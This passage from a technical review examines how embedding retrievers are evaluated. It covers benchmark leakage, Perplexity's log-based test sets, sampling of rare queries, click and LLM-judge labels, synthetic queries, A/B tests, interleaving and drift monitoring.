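Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*. They found that 69% of the 250 queries in Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles, have near-duplicates in MS MARCO or ORCAS, another large set of Bing training queries. They then trained retrieval models on a fixed number of these near-duplicates and an increasing number of other queries. Leakage could raise scores and change the ranking of systems, but the effects shrank as the leaked queries became a smaller and more realistic share of the training data.

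That result is fairly reassuring about accidental leaks, but less so about deliberate training on BEIR datasets, where the overlap can be a large part of the data. The contamination was also mild, because the leaked queries came with web pages from Bing, not with the news articles that count as correct answers in Robust04. The experiment used models built on BERT and T5 and needs repeating with current ones.

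*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests recent embedding models on altered versions of public test data, and some models' scores drop more than others'. On Banking77, where the task is to classify bank customers' questions, one small model scored 92.0 on the original data, ahead of a Mistral-based model with seven billion parameters at 90.9. On the altered data, the small model scored 79.6 and the larger one 84.6. However, Banking77 tests classification, not retrieval, and a model that has memorised nothing can still lose points because it is sensitive to wording, as some retrievers are.

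### Other causes of a gap between open and private scores

RTEB's open and private datasets differ in language and subject matter as well as in whether they are public. Seven of the 13 private sets involve French, German or Japanese, while only four of the 20 open ones are listed or described as covering languages other than English. Five of the open sets are about code, compared with two of the private ones. A reader of the launch post noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private sets and multilingual models tended to do better, and asked whether the mix of languages was the reason.

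This makes individual results hard to interpret. In the table, NV-Embed-v2 leads e5-mistral-7b-instruct by 0.072 on the open datasets and trails it by 0.040 on the private ones. This reversal would occur if NV-Embed-v2 had overfit or if it were weak in German.

A large gap can appear even when overfitting is an unlikely cause. stephantul compared two multilingual static models, which give each token a fixed vector whatever its context. Both predate RTEB, and their MTEB averages were 47.23 and 47.24. They scored 23.2 and 24.5 on RTEB's open datasets, but 36.6 and 43.7 on the private ones. The weaker model was trained to imitate a larger model, and the stronger one was trained on labelled pairs of similar sentences. stephantul had expected the opposite result and attributes the difference to the training method.

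Comparing two models' gaps between open and private scores removes any difficulty that affects both equally, but not the effect of their different strengths. Octen-Embedding-8B, which Octen built on Alibaba's Qwen3 series, leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 0.064 on the open datasets and 0.032 on the private ones. Some of that difference arises because the open datasets leave more room for improvement. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the lead is 24% on the open datasets and 15% on the private ones. The remaining difference could come from tuning to the open datasets or from differences in subject. Octen says it generated millions of training pairs to cover RTEB's languages and subjects, which prepares the model for the benchmark even if no test item was among them.

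To isolate overfitting, researchers would need new test queries from the same source as the public ones, with the same kind of documents and labelling method. If every retriever scored about 0.05 lower on the new queries, the queries would probably just be harder. If one retriever dropped by 0.15 while the others dropped by 0.05, contamination or selection would explain its larger drop much better than either explains any gap between RTEB's open and private averages.

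## Test sets built from production data

A company that runs a search service can take test queries from its own traffic, which outside developers can't have trained on. Perplexity built two benchmarks this way. Eslami and colleagues' results are the closest the company has come to publishing evidence for its claim about public benchmarks.

### PPLXQuery2Query

The first benchmark tests whether a model gives similar vectors to queries that led people to the same web page. Perplexity took search logs from five consecutive days, removed queries that could identify someone, and grouped the rest by destination URL, presumably the page the user opened. It kept groups of two or more queries and deleted exact duplicates. The earliest query in each group became a test query, and the others went into the corpus.

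Suppose three people reached Ontario's student aid page by typing "osap eligibility", "can permanent residents get osap" and "ontario student loans for newcomers". A model receives the first query and has to find the other two among up to 2.4 million queries. The table shows Recall@10, as a percentage, for 100,000 test queries.

| Model | 240,000 queries in corpus | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
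| pplx-embed-4B | 85.04 | 77.47 | 73.46 |
| pplx-embed-0.6B | 82.68 | 75.05 | 71.05 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 80.90 | 72.36 | 67.90 |
| BGE-M3 | 73.70 | 65.63 | 61.78 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 68.71 | 59.31 | 55.07 |

Grouping queries by URL requires no manual labeling, which is why the test can be so large. But a shared page is only a rough sign of shared meaning. Someone repaying a loan may open the same page as someone applying for one. And if two people with the same question open different pages, a model that groups their queries together gets no credit.

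The corpus consists entirely of queries, so this benchmark can't test how well a model retrieves messy web pages. It also loses some long-tail queries. If only one person looked up Arve Furset's birthplace that week, the page they opened had a single query and was excluded. The privacy filter probably removes other rare queries, because few people search for any one private individual.

### PPLXQuery2Doc

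The second benchmark runs 15,000 queries, 9,380 of them in English, against real web pages. Perplexity chose the queries by stratified sampling. It divided a query log into groups by intent (navigational or factual, for example), form (such as keywords or full questions), length and language, then drew some queries from each group. Unlike MS MARCO, this benchmark includes navigational queries, which come from people looking for a particular site.

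To label the pages, Perplexity ran each query through BM25 and three embedding models over a billion web pages. It merged the four rankings with its production engine's ranking by reciprocal rank fusion and counted every page above a threshold as relevant, without anyone judging whether the page answered the query.

The labels therefore measure agreement between search systems rather than usefulness. With the usual constant of 60, a page that all five systems rank 50th scores 5/110 = 0.045, while a page that BM25 and the production engine both rank first, but that none of the embedding models finds, scores 2/61 = 0.033. Embedding models have trouble with rare names, so the one page with Arve Furset's birthplace could easily get the lower score. If the threshold lay between the two scores, a retriever would get no credit for finding that page. A page stuffed with keywords, however, counts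 as relevant if enough of the systems rank it highly.

The table gives the English results as percentages.

| Model | Recall@10, 7.5 million pages | Recall@10, 15 million | Recall@10, 30 million | Recall@1000, 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-4B | 16.29 | 13.76 | 12.18 | 88.23 |
| pplx-embed-0.6B | 14.82 | 12.54 | 11.14 | 84.43 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 11.93 | 9.82 | 8.46 | 83.13 |
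| BGE-M3 | 11.37 | 9.42 | 8.12 | 78.23 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 10.50 | 8.59 | 7.42 | 77.90 |

Recall@10 is probably low because many pages are relevant to each query, as on TREC-COVID, though Eslami and colleagues don't report how many.

The three corpora have 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pages per query. These round numbers suggest that Perplexity filled the corpora with the retrievers' candidates rather than a random sample of web pages. Doing so would make the test harder, because most of the wrong pages would resemble right ones, but it would also leave out any junk pages that none of the four retrievers ranked highly.

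### Why the results differ from MTEB's

Perplexity's larger model, pplx-embed-4B, scores about the same as Qwen3-Embedding-4B on MTEB's multilingual retrieval tasks, but its Recall@1000 is 5.1 points higher on the 30 million English pages.

The choice of measure doesn't explain this. The Perplexity model's Recall@10 is also 44% higher than Qwen3's, so it would almost certainly lead on nDCG@10 too. Corpus size doesn't explain it either, at least within the range tested, because the five models rank in the same order by Recall@10 at every size. Pool bias should have worked against Perplexity's models, because Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3 were both used in choosing the labels, yet those two models take the last two places.

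The tie on MTEB is partly due to which tasks the benchmark happens to include. In per-task scores that Eslami and colleagues published later, Perplexity's larger model beats Qwen3-Embedding-4B by 82.40 to 51.51 on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles. Without that task, Qwen3-Embedding-4B would lead by about 1.75 points on average. Much of that lead comes from one legal dataset, AILAStatutes, where it is 20 points ahead. With both tasks removed, it would lead by 0.6 points.

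Perplexity's smaller model shows a clearer reversal, trailing Qwen3-Embedding-4B by 4.2 points on MTEB but beating it on both internal benchmarks. MTEB scores would therefore have been a poor guide to how the two models compare on Perplexity's tests.

These tests can't show that rare queries, noise or drift are why the models differ. The samples aren't stratified by query frequency, and the only groups with separate scores are English and the other languages. Neither benchmark varies the amount of noise or compares an earlier period with a later one, and the logs for PPLXQuery2Query cover only five days. The models could also differ for a reason unrelated to all three gaps, such as how much of their training data resembles web search.

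Outsiders can't check the results because the data are private. The company that built the tests also built the winning models, and it could have used the tests to choose between versions. It tried several proportions for merging two trained models before choosing one, and it doesn't name the data it used to compare them.

The version of the paper presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, keeps both benchmarks and the same scores but moves the details to an appendix. Its list of what public benchmarks miss still includes noisy documents and distribution shifts but drops long-tail queries, and Eslami and colleagues don't explain why. They acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the internal results because the logs and corpora can't be released.

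### Sampling rare queries from a log

Another company could test the long-tail claim by also stratifying its sample by query frequency. It would count how often each query string occurred in the past 30 days, divide the log into groups (for example, strings that occurred once, two to nine times, and ten or more times), and draw the same number of queries from each. Scoring the groups separately shows whether a retriever does worse on rare queries. Weighting each group's score by its share of traffic, as in the bias formula, gives the overall average.

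The weights given to queries matter as much as which queries are sampled. When Hong and colleagues labelled queries from the Weights & Biases support bot, they gave queries in a cluster a weight proportional to the cluster's size. Queries that the software couldn't place in any cluster got a fixed weight of 0.1, which they describe as low. These queries are the least like any others, so the weighting probably underweights much of the tail. If such queries made up 40% of the log, they should have had 40% of the total weight.

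Hong and colleagues examined 693 queries, found that 133 (19%) had no matching document in the company's documentation, and left these out of the scores. A production bot still receives such queries, so a test set could keep them in a separate group and record how often the system correctly returns nothing.

### How many queries a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether retriever A beats retriever B on rare queries. It runs both on the same queries and subtracts B's score from A's for each one. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, and d is the smallest average difference that matters to the team, it needs about

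n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

queries. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d, known as the test's power. With σ = 0.3 and d = 0.02, or two points, n is 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, about 1,760.

The team needs that many queries in each stratum where it wants to compare the retrievers, so three frequency groups would take about 5,300. Detecting a five-point difference takes only 282 per group. Testing A and B on the same queries reduces the number needed, because some queries are hard for every retriever, and subtracting the scores query by query removes that shared variation. If A and B were tested on different queries, the difference between two independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.31, would have a standard deviation of 0.44, which raises the requirement to about 3,800 queries for each retriever.

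If σ is about 0.3 on PPLXQuery2Doc, its 9,380 English queries are enough to detect a difference of 0.9 points, so chance can't explain a lead of 5.1. But five intents, four forms and three lengths make 60 combinations, and an even split would leave 156 queries in each, enough to detect only differences of at least 6.7 points.

Labelling takes the most work. Labelling the first ten results from each of the two retrievers for 1,760 queries requires up to 35,200 judgements, or nearly 300 hours at half a minute each. Builders therefore infer labels from clicks or have a language model judge the results.

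### Labels from clicks

People are more likely to notice a result near the top of the page, so they click it more often even when it is no better. A simple model treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the result × chance that it then attracts a click

Raw clicks underrate lower-ranked pages because fewer users look at them. Suppose users would click each of two pages 30% of the time they look at it. All users look at rank 1, but only 30% look as far as rank 5. The page at rank 1 gets clicks from 30% of users and the page at rank 5 from 9%, so the first seems more than three times as good. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who look at that rank gives 30% for both. A service can estimate those shares by shuffling the results for a small fraction of its users.

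The correction can't help with pages that the old engine never displayed, and it is unreliable for rare queries. If 30% of viewers click a good page and only two people type the query, the chance that neither clicks it is 49%. Clicks can also mislead for common queries, because a tempting title draws clicks to a useless page. And a person who reads a complete answer on the results page, or in an AI assistant's reply, may not click anything.

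*SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for testing simulated users, ranked ten retrieval systems by the behaviour of simulated users and then by relevance labels. When the users responded to relevance, the two rankings agreed well on all four datasets, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.77. When they clicked by position alone, agreement was no better than chance on three of the four. Real clicks lie somewhere between these extremes, and simulations can't show where.

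### Labels from language models

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a query and a document and decides how relevant the document is. Researchers usually report its agreement with people as Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale.

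*NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian Portuguese test collection, reports a weighted κ of 0.32 to 0.53 between language models and people, and 0.55 to 0.73 between people. *TRUE* (2025) reports values of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 between its model-based judge and people, with higher agreement when the grades are merged into two levels.

Agreement between the models in *NormasTCU* ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, higher than agreement between the people. Models can share the same mistakes, so this doesn't show that they were accurate. The six model judges were also only three models with two prompts each, and the 0.91 is the agreement between gpt-5-mini's judgments under its two prompts.

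Rankings of retrievers hold up better than individual labels. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites earlier work in which replacing human labels with a model's gave a Kendall's τ of 0.8 or more between the two rankings. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share a of relevant documents and wrongly accepts a share b of irrelevant ones. If the error rates are the same for both retrievers, then

measured difference in precision = true difference × (1 − a − b)

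If a and b are both 0.2, retrievers with true precision of 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.56 and 0.50. A true lead of ten points shrinks to six, but the better retriever still scores higher.

The ranking is no longer reliable if the judge is more lenient towards one retriever. If it wrongly accepts 30% of the second retriever's irrelevant results instead of 20%, that retriever scores 0.55, and the first retriever's lead almost disappears. Errors are also less likely to average out over a single query. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that a large earlier comparison found lower correlations when it compared systems topic by topic. It also reports that on Portuguese collections, model-made labels produced similar rankings for nDCG@10 but not for precision or recall in the first ten results, so a judge validated on one measure may not work for another.

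*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 82 queries from TREC's 2023 deep learning competition. On a scale of 0 to 3, GPT-4's grades were about 0.28 higher on average, mostly because it graded irrelevant documents as slightly relevant. Individual grades often differed by much more. A statistical model estimated that GPT-4's labels raised nDCG by about 0.21. The effect varies with the query and the documents, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

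Rahmani and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 favours systems built on GPT models, but their evidence for this is weaker. The extra advantage was statistically significant on mean average precision but not on nDCG. On mean average precision, GPT-4's labels slightly penalised systems that combined GPT with T5, an older model.

Spam is a particular danger for a benchmark of messy pages. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues showed in 2024 that some language models will label a passage relevant because it contains the query's words, even if it is otherwise useless. If such a model judged relevance for the benchmark, a retriever would score higher for ranking keyword-stuffed pages highly.

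A team can check its judge by having people label both retrievers' results for some queries in each stratum, then measuring the judge's error in the score difference between the retrievers. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries, the team can estimate the judge's average bias to within about 2.3 points from 300 queries. That is precise enough to detect a large bias but not to confirm a two-point lead.

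### Synthetic queries

Before launch, a service has no query log to sample, so developers often give a language model documents from the corpus and ask it to write a query that each one answers. Each document is then labeled as relevant to the query written from it.

Hong and colleagues tested how well this works for the Weights & Biases bot. They first used a language model to pick out documents that users might plausibly ask about, which reduced the corpus from 13,319 to 8,490. Over five rounds of revisions to the model's instructions, its agreement with human choices on 250 documents rose from 46% to 75.2%. The researchers revised the instructions using those same documents, so agreement on others may be lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote one query per document, given a description of the service and some real queries as examples.

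| Embedding model | Recall@10, real queries | Recall@10, generated | nDCG@10, real queries | nDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

The four models rank in the same order on generated and real queries by Recall@10, but the bottom two change places on nDCG@10. The report describes the generated scores as closely matching the real ones. That is fair for voyage-3-large's recall, but its nDCG@10 is 0.11 too high on generated queries. The inflation also varies between models. jina-embeddings-v3 beats text-embedding-3-small on Recall@10 by 0.072 on real queries but by only 0.002 on generated ones, so a team using the generated queries to choose between them would have thought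 them equal.

The method is less useful for documents that are already public. When the researchers asked Claude to write queries for an English Wikipedia dataset without showing it the original queries, 12% of Claude's queries were nearly identical to the originals, and some matched word for word. Claude had evidently memorised part of the benchmark.

A more general check is to rank many retrievers on real queries and again on synthetic ones, then correlate the two rankings. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) does this with questions from online forums in four languages. The check needs some real queries, but fewer than a full test set would.

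#### A university chatbot

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students at Warsaw University of Technology said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8. A generated question might be about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester, while a student wrote "Session end date?". The students' questions came from a survey, so they may be tidier or easier to remember than what people would type.

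Almost half (49%) of the students' questions could not be answered from any single page in the corpus, often because the answer depended on live data or personal details. The other 165 questions drew on only 53 pages, and a quarter of those questions needed the academic calendar. The generated questions all had answers and drew on 165 pages.

On the generated questions, hybrid retrieval put the right page in the first five results 89.6% of the time, against 84.9% for dense retrieval with the same software. On the students' questions, hybrid retrieval did so for 87 of 165 questions (52.7%) and dense retrieval for 90 (54.5%). Kucia and Gawlik conclude that BM25 contributes almost nothing to short real queries and that choosing hybrid retrieval based on synthetic evidence would only add delay. But with a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 165 questions can detect only differences of about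 6.5 points or more, so the test could have missed a benefit as large as the 4.7 points on the generated questions.

The students' questions are also a weak test because a system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 54.5% on them, the same as the best retriever. On the generated questions, it would score 23.3%. Real queries reflect demand, but when demand is this concentrated, the average score is a poor measure of how well a retriever matches pages to questions.

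#### The Danish encyclopedia

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search assistant of the Danish national encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They ran 1,000 queries from its logs and three sets of 1,000 synthetic queries through five search methods. Two of the methods use a language model to rewrite the query before searching. In one of them, HyDE, the model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches with that answer's vector. This can help with a vague query, but it is slow.

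Hussain and Nielbo report that, judging by synthetic queries, over 90% of queries need rewriting, but only 27.8% of real queries did. They call this gap the coverage illusion. The two figures appear to measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which plain hybrid search returned no documents. The 90% seems to come from the share of synthetic queries for which the rewriting methods did return documents (93–95%).

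A like-for-like comparison shows a much smaller difference. By the paper's counts, hybrid search returned nothing for 27.8% of real queries and for about 21% to 38% of queries in the synthetic sets. HyDE raised coverage by 14.2 points on real queries and by 32.9 points on the synthetic set written as keywords, but by only about 15 points on the synthetic set where hybrid search did best. Synthetic queries can exaggerate the value of rewriting, but how much depends on how they are written.

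The paper's better evidence comes from its test of a cascade, which tries hybrid search first, uses a rewriting method only if hybrid search finds no documents, and uses HyDE as a last resort. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On real queries, the cascade averaged 4.08 and took 66 seconds per query, while using HyDE every time averaged 3.94 and took 96 seconds. On two of the three synthetic sets, always using HyDE scored higher, by 0.05 and 0.14. A team that chose by quality scores on either of those sets would have picked the slower system, which scored lower on real queries.

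The judge model's scores seem good enough for this purpose. Three people rated 100 of the answers, and its average scores were at most 0.14 higher than theirs and ranked the methods in the same order.

Coverage is defined too loosely, because the cascade stops as soon as hybrid search, its first step, returns any document, useful or not. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the real queries whose sources the judge rated 4 or 5 for relevance, hybrid search's coverage fell from 72.2% to 56.9%. The scoring rule also makes coverage look decisive, because it automatically gives the lowest score to every query without documents.

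Making the cascade continue when it had found fewer than two or three documents lowered average quality slightly, from 4.03 to 3.98. Among the queries where hybrid search found something, HyDE gave a better answer 19.3% of the time and a worse one 21.2% of the time. The number of documents is a poor substitute for their quality, so a cascade that could detect poor sources might keep more of the improvements.

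For the encyclopedia, adding BM25 to dense retrieval raised coverage of real Danish queries from 62.6% to 72.2%, which also contradicts the Warsaw result on word matching. Encyclopedia users often type the name of a subject, which may also be an article's title, while a student who types "Timetable?" gives BM25 very little to match.

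## Checking offline scores against live traffic

A higher score on a company's own queries doesn't prove that its users will find what they need more often. To find out, the company has to show the new retriever's results to some users and measure what they do. Engineers call this online testing, as opposed to offline testing on stored queries and labels.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a service randomly assigns each visitor to the old or new system. It then compares the two groups on a measure such as click-through rate (how often a search leads to a click) or conversion rate (how often it leads to a purchase). Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance should come from the systems.

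These tests need a lot of traffic because people and their searches differ. Suppose half of all searches lead to a click, and a new retriever raises that share by half a percentage point. The sample-size formula from the last section, doubled because the groups contain different people, gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.005², or 156,800 searches per group. A support bot with 500 queries a day would need more than a year and a half to fill both groups.

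The two groups can also affect each other. Search engines often use past clicks to rank pages, and Musgrave, Han and Gupta's *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* explains that both groups usually share this click record. If users of the new system click a good page, it may also rise in the old system's results, which would shrink the measured difference.

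### Interleaving

Interleaving mixes the results of both systems into one list. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the old system ranks five listings a, b, c, d, e and the new one ranks b, c, a, f, g. After a coin toss, the old system goes first and adds a, then the new system adds b. The next unused listing on both lists is c, so it goes in without credit to either system. The old system then adds d and the new one adds f, so the user gets a, b, c, d, f.

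When a user books from a list that mixes results from the old and new systems, the system that supplied the booked result gets the credit. The service then compares how many users favoured each system. Each system supplies the first result half the time, so users who click at random favour neither on average.

Interleaving needs less traffic partly because each person compares both systems, which removes most of the variation between people. It also detects differences that click-through rate misses. Suppose the new system ranks the right page first and the old one ranks it third. Most people will click it either way, so an A/B test shows the same click-through rate for both. In an interleaved list, the page enters as the new system's choice, so the click counts for that system. Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023) found in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* that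 interleaving is more efficient when a result's relevance affects whether people stop looking.

Interleaving needs far less data than A/B testing. *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons* (Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, 2015) cites a comparison in which A/B tests needed 145 times as much data. DoorDash lists gains at seven companies, ranging from about tenfold to as much as 500-fold at DoorDash itself.

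Interleaving doesn't always pick the system that wins the A/B test. Airbnb compared the two methods on 29 changes to its ranking. The methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and the correlation between the measured effects was 0.6, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, but some is systematic. A ranker that traded a little booking probability for another goal did no harm in an A/B test but lost badly in interleaving, because the old system's listings looked better beside its own. A retriever that avoids near-duplicates could suffer similarly, since the other system would put near-duplicates back into the combined list.

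### Rare queries and AI agents

A/B tests and interleaving can both measure rare queries as a group, because together these queries make up much of the traffic. But the two methods provide little information about any one kind of rare query. For a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic, the A/B test in the example would need more than 300 million searches in total. Even if interleaving needed only a fiftieth as many, it would still need about six million.

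One precaution is to check each group of queries offline before launch. In *Are We There Yet?*, Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues suggest rejecting a new retriever if it does significantly worse on any important group, such as queries with rare words. But this test can miss a real loss in a small group. With 50 queries and a standard deviation of 0.3, a loss has to reach about 0.12 before the test will usually detect it.

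Searches by AI agents are even harder to evaluate, because an agent typically receives the text of the results and has nothing to click. The retailer Target filtered bots out of the experiment described below. A service could count follow-up searches instead of clicks. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that people changed their queries 1.45% less often when Baidu tested an AI search system on 1% of its traffic. But agents often repeat their queries, so the count would be noisy for them. A company that runs both the agent and the search engine could assign whole tasks at random and grade the final answers, though the language model's mistakes would also add noise.

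### Whether offline gains carry over

The most encouraging evidence that offline scores predict live results comes from Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of rankers by interleaving their results and counting the units shoppers bought. When the offline labels recorded purchases, nDCG@10 agreed with the live result in 93.9% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference. When the labels were estimated purchase probabilities, corrected for position, agreement over all pairs fell to about 73–75%.

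The figure is high partly because the offline test and the live measure both used purchases. The researchers also replayed the queries shortly after shoppers typed them, which left little time for drift. The result supports only offline tests that are built from fresh logs and matched to the live measure, not offline tests in general.

*Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) tested three ways of ordering the combined results of several retrievers at Target. The first uses a trained ranking model, the second adds past clicks and purchases, and the third also gives purchases more weight in training. Each ran on 5% of search traffic for two weeks. The old system had an nDCG@8 of 0.662, and the live figures are changes relative to that system.

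| System | nDCG@8 | Click-through, all queries | Conversion, all queries | Conversion, common queries | Conversion, rare queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ranking | 0.717 | +0.26% | +1.28% | +2.23% | +1.91% |
| With past behaviour | 0.780 | +1.52% | +2.38% | +4.39% | +1.89% |
| With purchase weighting | 0.799 | +1.46% | +2.85% | +5.27% | +1.88% |

The offline scores ranked the systems in the same order as overall conversion did. But the rise in nDCG from 0.717 to 0.799 brought no gain in conversion for rare queries, possibly because past clicks and purchases are scarce for them. The offline data also excluded queries that led to no purchase that week, so the rarest queries had little influence on nDCG.

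Other studies are too small to show much about how well offline scores predict live results. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's relevance score moved in the same direction as live results in four A/B tests at Snap. If agreement and disagreement were equally likely, all four would agree by chance one time in 16. Even 20 experiments may not be enough. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which concerns code editing rather than search, one offline measure's rank correlation with dismissed suggestions had a 95% interval from −0.92 to +0.34 in one phase of testing.

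Gains in first-stage retrieval often shrink before they reach the user. When LinkedIn replaced the embeddings behind a people-recommendation feature, click-through rose by 7.5%. *PAIR* (2026) describes this as smaller than the offline gain because the same ranker still reordered the candidates. Running several retrievers in parallel can also shrink the gain, since another retriever may already have found the same page as the new one. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline measures tracked revenue less closely at the first retrieval stage than at the next.

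These studies test whether a company's own offline data predicts its live results, which should be easier than predicting them from BEIR or MTEB scores. None of the studies compares live results with scores on those benchmarks.

### Baidu's random and tail test sets

*Pre-trained Language Model for Web-scale Retrieval in Baidu Search* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) evaluated retrieval on rare queries both offline and in live traffic. It used one offline test set of 18,247 random queries and another of 78,910 tail queries, each searched at most ten times a week. For each query, it counted the top ten results from Baidu's own engine as relevant and used other queries' results as wrong answers.

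A new dense retriever raised Recall@10 from 85.2% to 87.9% on random queries and from 65.8% to 71.1% on tail queries. These gains are more informative than the gap between the random and tail scores, because each gain compares two retrievers on the same data. The tail set had almost seven times as many query-document pairs, so its lower scores don't prove that rare queries are harder.

In live traffic, Baidu's new system also gained more on rare queries than on random ones. Baidu's interleaving score is the share of comparisons the new system won, with ties counted as half, minus 50%. It was +0.37% for random queries and +0.99% for queries with a frequency below three. When experts compared final results side by side, the new system's wins exceeded its losses by 3.5% of random queries and 7.5% of tail queries. In a one-week A/B test over all queries, clicks rose by only 0.31%.

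This is good evidence that a separate tail test can show a real improvement that a random sample understates. However, it is only one comparison between two systems, and the labels come from the old engine's results.

### Relevance labels in live experiments

Pinterest adds relevance labels to its A/B tests so it doesn't have to rely on clicks alone. In *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026), Wang, Whitworth and colleagues sample queries that occurred in both test groups and collect each group's top 25 results for each query. A model that reads text and images, trained on about 800,000 human labels, grades every result from 1 to 5. The researchers then compare the two groups query by query.

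With cheap labels, Pinterest could use larger samples, stratified by subject and popularity. The smallest change it could reliably detect fell from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. Most of the improvement came from stratification, which halved the standard deviation even with the same 2,000 queries.

The model's errors largely cancel when it compares two systems. For queries with fewer than ten searches, its scores were 0.021 too high on average, but the error in the difference between the groups averaged only 0.001. The errors may not cancel if the new system resembles the judging model. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the team kept human labels for experiments that changed the relevance-ranking model.

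The sampling still leaves out many rare queries because Pinterest drops those that occur in only one group. If each group has 5% of traffic, a query that ten different people type has only about a 15% chance of occurring in both, and a query typed once cannot occur in both. Pinterest regards this restriction as deliberate, not as a bias toward common queries. Running both systems on every sampled query would make the restriction unnecessary.

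### When clicks and relevance disagree

If a retriever scores higher offline but gets fewer clicks, the offline test may still be right, because clicks can be misleading in the ways described earlier. Personalising results can also raise engagement while putting irrelevant results at the top, so Pinterest measures relevance separately.

Live measures can also move in opposite directions. On rare queries, Target's third system lowered click-through by 2.23% but raised conversion by 1.88%. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) tested recommendations on five groups of shoppers at the retailer OTTO, with about 26.5 million impressions. Higher Recall@20 predicted more clicks but a lower conversion rate, so no offline score could have agreed with both measures.

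When a new system scores better offline but doesn't get more clicks, a team can have people compare its results with the old system's without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new results, the clicks may be misleading, or a later ranker may have hidden the improvement from users. If they prefer the old ones, the offline test probably has bad labels or the wrong queries. A team that blames the live measure whenever the two disagree can never discover that its test set is bad, so it should choose before the experiment starts which measure will settle a disagreement.

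### Monitoring drift after launch

A successful A/B test shows that a new retriever did better during the weeks the test ran. Hofstätter and colleagues warn that this advantage may disappear if the data drift after launch, so a service needs to keep checking that it still holds.

The easiest check compares this week's queries with those of a reference week. The service sorts both into the same groups, with an extra group for queries that fit none of the others, and adds up the absolute changes in each group's share. Half that sum is the fraction of traffic that has moved between groups. That fraction times the difference between the retriever's best and worst group scores is the most the new mix could change the average score. In the earlier example of a year's drift, this maximum is 0.10.

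A second check tracks the share of queries without a useful result. Dense retrieval returns the nearest documents even when none is relevant, so counting empty results pages isn't enough. A person or a model has to judge a sample of results.

Daily judging can be expensive even when a model does it. For the related task of measuring how often certain kinds of content appear in each experiment, Pinterest uses a cheaper substitute for its language model. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the substitute's 95% interval contained the language model's estimate in 92% of about 300 audits, which is close to the target. A monitor built this way still needs regular audits.

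The third check is to run the same sample of queries, perhaps 300, every month and label the current results each time. Since the queries stay the same, a lower score suggests that the documents or the standard for a right answer has changed. The judge must also stay the same, because a stricter one could lower the score even if retrieval hadn't worsened. If the score holds steady on the fixed sample but is lower on a fresh one, the queries have probably changed.

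A simple weekly check would alert the team when any of 50 query groups has a share of traffic more than 1.96 standard errors from its reference value. If nothing had changed and the groups were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in 92% of weeks (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Raising the threshold to 3.29 standard errors cuts that to about 5% of weeks, or two or three false alarms a year.

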